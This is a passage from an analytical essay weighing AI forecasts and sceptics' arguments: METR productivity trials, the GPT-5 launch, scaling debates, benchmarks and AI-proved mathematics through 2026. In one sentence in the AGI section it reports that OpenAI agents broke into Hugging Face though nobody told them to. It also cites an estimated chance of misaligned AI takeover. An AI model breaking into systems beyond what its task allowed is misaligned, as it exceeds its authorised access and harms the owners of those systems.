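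The experienced programmers didn't have to use AI on the tasks that allowed it, so the slowdown means that they misjudged when the tools would help them, and kept misjudging it after months of practice. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI was useless to programmers in general. The programmers in the study knew their code unusually well, which left less for an AI to add.

In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out zero effect.

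METR considers these numbers unreliable and thinks the real speed-up was probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged participation. The first trial had some of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in that trial recalls not wanting to risk important or daunting tasks on a coin flip.

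METR has since tried cheaper methods. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code in January 2026 and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13, which METR treats as a loose upper limit. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers that spring. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, reported the smallest gains of any group.

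Work on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, provides similar evidence. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated how long 41 people's contributions to Codex's public code would have taken by hand. In the last quarter of 2025, they did at least twelve hours' worth of work by this measure on 7% of their working days. By the second quarter of 2026, they did so on 25%. Epoch does not consider this proof that AI caused the rise, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without it.

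The 19% slowdown was a sound result for the tools of early 2025, but it no longer describes the tools people use. Critics still cite it as evidence that AI coding is hype. The finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them has held up, so self-reported gains of two or three times are probably too high, though some gain is now likely.

### Other forecasts by company leaders

The table scores some other well-known forecasts by the same rule, taking the latest date that each speaker gave.

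| Speaker and date | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (Tesla), April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | End of 2020 | Missed |
| Elon Musk (xAI), March 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single person in 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Missed on average at the firms that Chen and Stratton studied |
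| Sam Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can work out novel insights likely to arrive in 2026 | End of 2026 | Met, in mathematics |
| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | AI may do most or all of a software engineer's work in six to twelve months | January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI), February 2026 | AI will fully automate most tasks in white-collar jobs such as law and accounting in 12 to 18 months | August 2027 | Not yet due |
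| Elon Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any person by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | Models as intelligent as Nobel laureates across many fields in two, three or maybe four years (70–80% confident) | March 2029 | Not yet due |

It is debatable whether Musk's 2024 forecast came true, because "smarter" has no agreed test and AI models of 2025 did beat most people at some things. But in January 2026 Musk set a new date for the same achievement, which suggests it hadn't happened yet. Altman's successful forecast was the vaguest of the eight, but the Millennium Prize solution that OpenAI announced in September 2026 clearly satisfies it. OpenAI has also set dates for automating its own researchers.

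This list can't give a reliable success rate, because these forecasts are famous for being bold, and bold forecasts fail more often than dull ones. The misses do support a weaker conclusion, that AI tends to arrive later than company leaders say. This weakens the premise that superintelligence is close, on which the urgency of stopping AI developers depends. But the delay can be short. Anthropic took more than twice the longest time Amodei had forecast to approach 90% of merged lines, yet it was late by well under a year, which is less time than legislatures often need to pass a bill.

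A missed date settles little about how dangerous AI is. Redwood criticises Amodei's "hype-y" predictions, but in the same article it puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over the world within ten years at about 20%.

### Simon and Lighthill

Sometimes the delay is much longer. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Machines still cannot do this, decades after his 1985 deadline. In the late 1950s, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within a decade, and he won the bet in 1978.

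Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. In his 1973 report, he concluded that no part of AI had yet had the major impact its researchers had promised. He put much of the blame on the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program has to search grows far faster than the problem itself. Methods that worked on toy puzzles therefore failed on real ones. The council then cut its support for AI, and research survived at only a few British universities until the government began funding it again in the 1980s.

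British officials slowed AI research because they thought it was not working, not because they thought it was dangerous. Someone who thinks the companies' claims are hype could make Lighthill's case for withdrawing public money today, but it would have less effect, since private investors now pay for most frontier research. Lighthill was right about the methods of his time, but that does not make him right about later ones. Modern language models learn from data and do not rely on the kind of search he criticised.

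### Sceptics who missed

Sceptics give fewer dates. Many say that AI will never do something, which a single counterexample can refute but no deadline can confirm. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. LeCun might reply that a correct answer does not show understanding, but listeners had heard a forecast about what models could learn, and on that reading his forecast was wrong.

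In 1997, after a computer had beaten the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before one beat people at the board game Go. It happened nineteen years later. Gary Marcus has given a specific date, which has not yet passed. In 2022 he offered Musk a bet of $100,000 that AI would not manage three of five tasks by the end of 2029. The tasks include working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description.

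Forecasts that come with probabilities allow a finer comparison. One common method divides the probability the better forecaster gave to what actually happened by the probability the other forecaster gave it, then takes the base-2 logarithm to get the better forecaster's advantage in bits. Redwood estimated that Amodei's range of three to six months implied about a 65% chance that AI would be writing 90% of the code by the sixth month, and so a 35% chance that it would not. Someone who put the chance of a miss at 75% would have scored log<sub>2</sub>(0.75/0.35), or about 1.1 bits, against Amodei. Redwood, which had expected a miss, claimed a little over one bit.

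In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists and other subject experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on questions about politics and economics, gave it 2.3%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold medal standard. In the same tournament, the superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, against 3% among the AI experts. Being wrong about the olympiad does not make the superforecasters wrong about extinction, but a government that relied on their low estimate would be relying on people who had expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did.

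## GPT-5 and the argument that language models cannot reach general intelligence

Some critics argue that language models will never reach AGI, however long companies keep improving them. If they are right, superintelligence is not close, and the most urgent reason for halting development no longer applies. The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 gave these critics their best evidence to that point, and much of the press sided with them.

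### The launch

OpenAI had itself raised expectations for GPT-5. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI", and shortly before the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star from a Star Wars film. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called the model "a significant leap in intelligence". In the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, Altman likened GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in any topic.

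Within hours of GPT-5's launch, users were posting examples of its elementary mistakes. In one of OpenAI's launch charts, the bar for 52.8% was taller than the bar for 69.1%. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, found GPT-5 marginally better than earlier models for some uses and worse for others, and noted that more than 4,000 people had signed a petition to bring back its predecessor, GPT-4o. OpenAI brought it back. In *GPT-5*, a post published two days after the launch, Marcus reported that the odds on the betting site Polymarket that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of the month had fallen from 75% to 14% in an hour.

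Part of the trouble came from the router that picks between GPT-5's fast model and a slower one that reasons before it answers. The router broke on the first day, so GPT-5 seemed much less capable than it was. Altman later admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" parts of the launch. But his claim that GPT-5 talks like a PhD-level expert was hype in the sense of exaggeration, and even people who liked the model rejected it. PJ Hagerty, who promotes AI for IBM, praised the model's handling of business documents in IBM's *GPT-5 wants to be your coder, tutor and thought partner*, but responded to Altman's claim with "It does not."

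Marcus also drew the larger conclusion that the bet on scaling (improving models by training them with more computing power and data) had plainly failed. GPT-3 had been a radical advance on GPT-2, and GPT-4 on GPT-3, but GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4, a month-old model from Musk's company xAI, and did worse than it on the ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles. Six months earlier, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) had put investment in scaling at roughly half a trillion dollars. *OpenAI's Waterloo?* counted CNN, Futurism and the New Yorker among the outlets that had come to share his view.

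A bad launch can't show that a method has reached its limit, since OpenAI may have built a mediocre model or released a good one badly. The critics also needed a reason to think later models would fail, and they gave several.

### Problems unlike the training data

Marcus has made the same argument since 1998:

1. A neural network learns by fitting examples.
2. It does well on problems that resemble those examples and unreliably on problems that don't.
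3. General intelligence has to cope with problems that resemble nothing seen before.
4. More data covers more problems but never all of them, so scaling alone will not produce general intelligence.

He wants developers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and with a lasting internal model of the world. Chess is his favourite example. The rules of chess appear many times in a language model's training data, yet GPT-5 still made illegal moves.

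The GPT-5 post relies heavily on *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025), an Arizona State University study that appeared the same week. The researchers trained models on small puzzles about strings of letters, such as moving each letter thirteen places along the alphabet or rotating the letters' positions. They then tested the models on combinations, lengths and formats left out of the training. The models did well on familiar forms, but their performance broke down as the tests moved away from them, and they sometimes wrote out plausible steps that led to a wrong answer.

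The study's main experiments used small models that the researchers had trained from scratch, because nobody can tell what lies outside a commercial model's training data when that data is secret. Marcus therefore overstated the result when he wrote that the study had shown this weakness "even in the latest, greatest models". The study shows that the weakness exists in a controlled setting, but not how much of it remains in a model trained on a large part of everything people have written.

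The best reply is to dispute step 4. A model doesn't have to cover every problem if it can turn a strange problem into a familiar one, for instance by writing a program and running it. Since 2025, models have also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, whose answers were not in any training data. Marcus can respond that mathematics has a fixed language and allows automatic checking, so success there does not guarantee success in an unfamiliar kitchen. That is fair, but it means the limit applies only to some problems, and the argument can't be used to predict which ones.

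### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun's objection concerns long outputs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and bases each on what it has already written. Suppose that every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from. If the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is

P = (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>.

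LeCun has shown this formula in talks since 2023 and concludes that the problem is not fixable without a major redesign. The same formula applies to the steps of an agent's task:

| Chance of a fatal error per step | Success over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The arithmetic is correct, and it explains why an agent that is right 99% of the time can be useless for long jobs. But the table also shows that cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets the model do a task ten times as long with the same chance of success. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% per step looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets an agent do 1,000-step tasks as reliably as it used to do 100-step tasks.

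Self-correction has the same effect. A model that makes an error on 1% of steps but immediately catches 90% of its errors has a fatal error rate of 0.1%, which moves it down one row. Catching 99% moves it down two. If the model can also go back and repair old mistakes, its chance of success need not fall as the task gets longer. If at each step the model spoils sound work with probability *e* and repairs flawed work with probability *r*, then over a long task the work will be sound a fraction r / (r + e) of the time. With *e* at 1% and *r* at 20%, that is about 95%, whether the task takes a thousand steps or a million.

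The formula therefore fails as a proof of impossibility, because it assumes that no error can be undone. It still describes real agents well. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) found that METR's data on software tasks roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need for the task. On that model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 99% chance only on tasks that take a person about 50 seconds. However, METR had found that the length of task agents could finish half the time was doubling about every seven months. LeCun was right about how success declines as tasks get longer, but wrong that the decline would stay as steep.

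A model also needs some way to detect a mistake before it can correct it. Tests can reveal mistakes in code, and proof checkers can reveal them in proofs. Legal strategies and research plans have no comparable check, so the problem of compounding errors is much closer there to what LeCun described.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, two months before GPT-5, researchers at Apple published an experiment that seemed to show the errors as they happened. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty could be raised gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves,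 so three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Past a certain difficulty, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The Apple researchers saw this as evidence of fundamental barriers to general reasoning, and Marcus called it a possible knockout blow.

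The dispute over the test design began within days. Alex Lawsen, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), made three objections:

- The models had to list every move, so large towers ran into the limit on how much they could write.
- Some of the puzzles had no solution. In one, pairs of people cross a river in a boat that holds three, and with six or more pairs nobody can get everyone across under the rules. The researchers had scored the models as failing these.
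- When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, the models wrote a correct one.

Lawsen credited Anthropic's Claude as a co-author, and later said that the piece had begun as a joke and contained errors. The objection about the impossible puzzles is still right, but the one about space is only partly right. At ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows twelve discs (4,095 moves) but not thirteen (8,191), and the models were failing well before that point.

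Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran both of Apple's puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. The models still stumbled on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could solve it in stages. They easily handled river crossings with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable ones. Apple's Tower of Hanoi result therefore held up, but its river-crossing result was an artefact of including unsolvable puzzles.

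*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) then showed a way to stop errors from accumulating on one long task. The researchers gave a small, cheap OpenAI model a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They split the job into single moves, told the model the strategy, sampled several answers for each move and took the one that led the vote by a set margin. The system made no mistakes. Simple majority voting shows why this works. If each answer is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of finishing 1,000 moves without a mistake is 0.004%. A majority of three is wrong 0.03% of the time, which raises that chance to 74%, and a majority of five is wrong 0.001% of the time, which raises it to 99%. Voting does nothing when a model makes the same mistake every time, and the researchers had supplied the strategy. But they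 used an existing language model, without the redesign that LeCun thought necessary.

### A proof that learning it is intractable

The psychologist and computer scientist Iris van Rooij and her co-authors make a more general claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, but argue that nobody could obtain it by training a machine on examples, even under ideal conditions.

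The proof concerns an imaginary engineer with perfect data, who can draw as many examples as needed from a distribution *D* of situations paired with suitable human behaviour. The engineer must find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that picks a suitable behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would, which is a very low bar. The proof shows that a fast general method for finding such programs would also yield a fast, randomised method for solving every problem in NP, a large class that includes many scheduling and routing problems. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Without that limit, the time needed soon exceeds the age of the universe. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no fast, randomised method for solving every problem in NP exists.

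In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) disputes the inference from the theorem to AI. The proof is about methods that must work for any distribution *D*, including ones a mathematician builds to hide a hard problem, whereas engineers need a method that works for one highly structured distribution, the behaviour of actual people. Finding the shortest tour through a set of cities is also NP-hard in general, yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest tour through 85,900 points in the layout of a microchip. Guerzhoy adds that real learning systems are biased towards certain kinds of pattern, which a proof about them would have to take into account.

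The objection succeeds. Without some restriction on *D*, the same reasoning would seem to rule out learning to predict how proteins fold, which neural networks do well. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of the easy cases, as a defender of the proof could point out, but that leaves open the question van Rooij and her colleagues set out to settle.

### Whether "AGI" means anything

Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, thinks general intelligence is a confused goal. In *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025), he argues that nobody has defined it in a way that others accept, and that fear of it depends on assumptions nobody has justified. One is that machines will develop aims of their own, but Mueller says they pursue goals that people set. Another is that intelligence brings unlimited physical power, but a computer depends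 on electricity, hardware and people to run it. He wants governments to regulate particular uses of AI, with medical regulators handling medical AI and copyright law handling training data.

He is right that the term is hard to pin down, as OpenAI's changing definitions show. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to fix this in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They divided human cognition into ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing, weighted them equally, and compared models with a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Other researchers may reject the list or the equal weights, but the definition does specify what a model would have to do.

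The case for stopping developers also doesn't depend on the term "general intelligence". An AI system that can break into most computer networks and copy itself would be dangerous whether or not it is generally intelligent. Mueller's point about aims has been harder to maintain since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. People had set the agents' goal, but nobody had told them to break in.

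### What researchers expect

The critics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025 in the report of its panel on the future of AI research. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey drew 475 responses, mostly from academics, and did not sample AI researchers at random. Its wording also leaves unclear what counts as a current approach. For example, models that learn by trial and error to reason for an hour before answering were hardly current when the panel was preparing its report.

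In the same survey, 70% of respondents opposed halting research aimed at AGI until researchers have a way to fully control such systems. The panel did not ask them why. Some may have thought a halt unnecessary because the research would fail anyway, but others wanted it to continue with safeguards. The survey also found that 82% thought AGI built by private companies should be publicly owned.

Surveys about when AI will reach general intelligence are no easier to interpret. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. For the full automation of every occupation, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Because the wording of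 the question moved the answer by 69 years, these forecasts are weak evidence for any policy.

A later survey, in late 2025, asked the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts about concrete scenarios instead. On average, they gave a 23% probability to rapid progress by 2030, in which AI outperforms any software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks, and 28% to slow progress, in which AI remains a useful assistant. These figures don't contradict the 76%, since AGI could arrive by some route other than scaling. But the panel was far from sharing the confidence that critics took from GPT-5, since it gave rapid progress nearly a one in four chance within five years.

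### Did progress stall?

Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its framework gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, then chooses the values that best fit the known results under the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch can compare two models that never took the same test because the values come from many overlapping tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

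| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

These scores help explain the disappointment. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4, but OpenAI had already released most of that improvement in o1 and o3. For paying customers who had used o3, the gain was three points, while for people who had only used GPT-4o it was about 20. Some people in the second group still signed the petition to bring GPT-4o back, so what users like is not the same as what benchmarks measure.

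The next 24 points took 15 months, about half as long as the 24 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. At 14 a year, the record in November 2026 would have been about 168, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored six points above that. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a real change of pace by fitting different curves to older results and checking how well each predicted newer ones. It found strong evidence on three of four measures that reasoning models had driven an acceleration. At METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) see the same trend in the skills that AI research needs, and report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these skills are also getting harder to measure.

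In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) objects to all such comparisons because nobody has a scale on which one more point always means the same amount of capability, as a degree Celsius is always the same amount of heat. The two stretches of 24 points may therefore represent unequal gains. If the upper end of the index exaggerates differences, a steady rise on it could hide a slowdown. This is a serious problem for anyone who says that AI is accelerating, including Epoch. But refuting the claim that progress stopped in August 2025 doesn't require such a scale, because later models beat GPT-5 across a wide range of tests and did things it could not do.

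### Where the gains came from

Marcus had attacked pure scaling in particular, and the figures support him more on that point. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. A model that on average gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 10 has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and at 1 in 8 the loss is about 2.1. More computing power and data reliably lower the loss, so a believer in pure scaling would expect capability to track it closely.

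A language model's loss often doesn't track its capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model tries tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Loss can also improve faster than capabilities. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in what the models can do, and researchers don't agree on why.

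Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency grew about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take under 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two years.

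Critics who said that scaling alone would not be enough were largely right, but they were wrong to infer that the companies had nothing else. The disclosure also creates a problem for people who want a pause, because many of their plans rely on counting chips and limiting the largest training runs. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying computing power, because dangerous models may soon need too little of it for inspectors to notice. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had spoken only of "most" models and that the largest probably used more computing power. If so, limits on computing power would still catch the most capable models, at least for a while.

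### Easy questions

GPT-5's successors still fail in ways that Marcus would recognise. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that researchers at Google built from questions people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The test has 544 questions, in families of four close variants, and the researchers ran 18 models on it.

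The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and each solved every problem family at least some of the time. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 86%. Chance alone would produce some gap, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time if its errors are random. Across all 18 models, the gap ranged from 8 percentage points for the most consistent to 80 for the least.

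The researchers kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in at least one of four attempts, so the failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models longer to think helped much less with visual perception than with text. The gap between models and people on text is closing. On SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations, the human baseline is 83.7%, based on nine people. Its makers have crossed out the statement that this beats every model they tested.

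Inconsistency matters more at work than on a quiz, because an employer has to find the bad answers before using the good ones. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. AGI, as OpenAI's charter defines it, is therefore still some way off.

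### How Marcus has changed his position

In 2022, Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. In July 2025, he argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that the newest models had improved because they could write and run code, which uses the symbols and rules he had always recommended. In the GPT-5 post, he describes the wall as "real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others", and says that nobody should still believe *pure* scaling will lead to AGI. He admits he was wrong in one prediction, that OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable.

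This narrower claim fits the evidence far better than the claim of a general stall. It also leaves room for the companies to succeed, because OpenAI and Anthropic now train their models with reinforcement learning and equip them with code, search and proof checkers. Marcus can count their progress as support for his position. The narrower claim can't justify opposing a halt on the grounds that the companies are bound to fail.

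## Mathematics: from a withdrawn claim to solved famous problems

Outsiders can check AI models' work in mathematics better than in almost any other field. In October 2025, two months after the disappointing launch of GPT-5, an OpenAI executive announced that the model had solved ten open problems, but it had solved none of them. Thirteen months later, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

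### Ten problems that already had answers

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of them. Bloom marks a problem "open" when he knows of no paper that solves it, so an "open" problem may already have been solved. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the list went from open to solved, and some of the solutions were already years old, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

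In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had joined OpenAI, and a colleague used GPT-5 to search for such forgotten solutions. Sellke's post about the results described ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found papers that he did not know about (eWeek, *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*). Weil deleted his post. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, wrote "this is embarrassing" (*OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math*), and Yann LeCun mocked the claim (Particle.news, *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*).

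Weil's announcement was hype because it was false, though he may simply have misread Sellke's wording. An executive's careless post is weak evidence of what the next model will be able to do, although Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took it as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was getting fuzzier. GPT-5's literature search was still useful. According to a tally started by the mathematician Terence Tao, AI tools helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved over the following months, mostly through the same kind of search.

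### From known answers to new ones

FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, also consists of problems that someone has already solved, but Epoch keeps nearly all of them unpublished so that models can't look up the answers. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

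First Proof came closer to real research. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians took ten problems from their own unpublished work and gave AI developers a week to solve them. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, at first thought six of the solutions were right, then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

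In May 2026 another unreleased OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture that was still open, so this time the model could not have found the answer in an existing paper. The conjecture concerned how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, had once tried to disprove it and failed.

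### How a computer checks a proof

AI can now produce proofs much faster than experts can review them, so mathematicians increasingly use proof checkers. The most popular is Lean, a programming language in which people or machines can write a theorem and its proof.

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. In an ordinary program, a variable of the type "whole number" can hold 7 but not a word. In Lean, a variable of the type "2 = 2" can hold only a proof that 2 equals 2. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Long proofs consist of enormous numbers of such steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows the rules. Only the kernel needs to be trustworthy (Freer and Subramanian, 2026, *Lean*), so the proof can come from a professor, a student or an unreliable language model.

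Lean's library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that mathematicians can build on. Even so, translating a proof into Lean or a similar language used to take years. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The translation came to 13 million lines.

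A company can still mislead people with Lean code, or mislead itself. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, sets out four questions to ask:

1. Does the statement in Lean match the one in the paper? Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* never equals *c<sup>n</sup>* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A careless translation allows zero, and since 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, the translated statement is false. Lean will accept it as a statement anyway, though nobody will be able to prove it.
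2. Does the code compile, that is, run through Lean without errors? For the Fermat proof, this took a machine with 96 processor cores.
3. Does the code prove that statement, or a different one?
4. Is the proof valid? Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that makes any unproved goal disappear. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, uses it to "prove" that 2 = 2. Lean's kernel has also had a bug that put its reliability in doubt, so careful checkers run several separately written kernels.

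Outsiders can answer all four questions from the published code, without needing access to the model or having to trust the company that trained it.

### The results of autumn 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇<sup>2</sup>u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity and *f* any outside force, such as stirring. Viscosity smooths a flow out, but the term (u·∇)u, which describes the flow carrying itself along, can concentrate the motion. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it does not. Under a certain smooth outside force, the equations "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite, which is impossible in nature. Under the official statement of this Millennium Prize problem, proving a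 blow-up of this kind counts as solving it.

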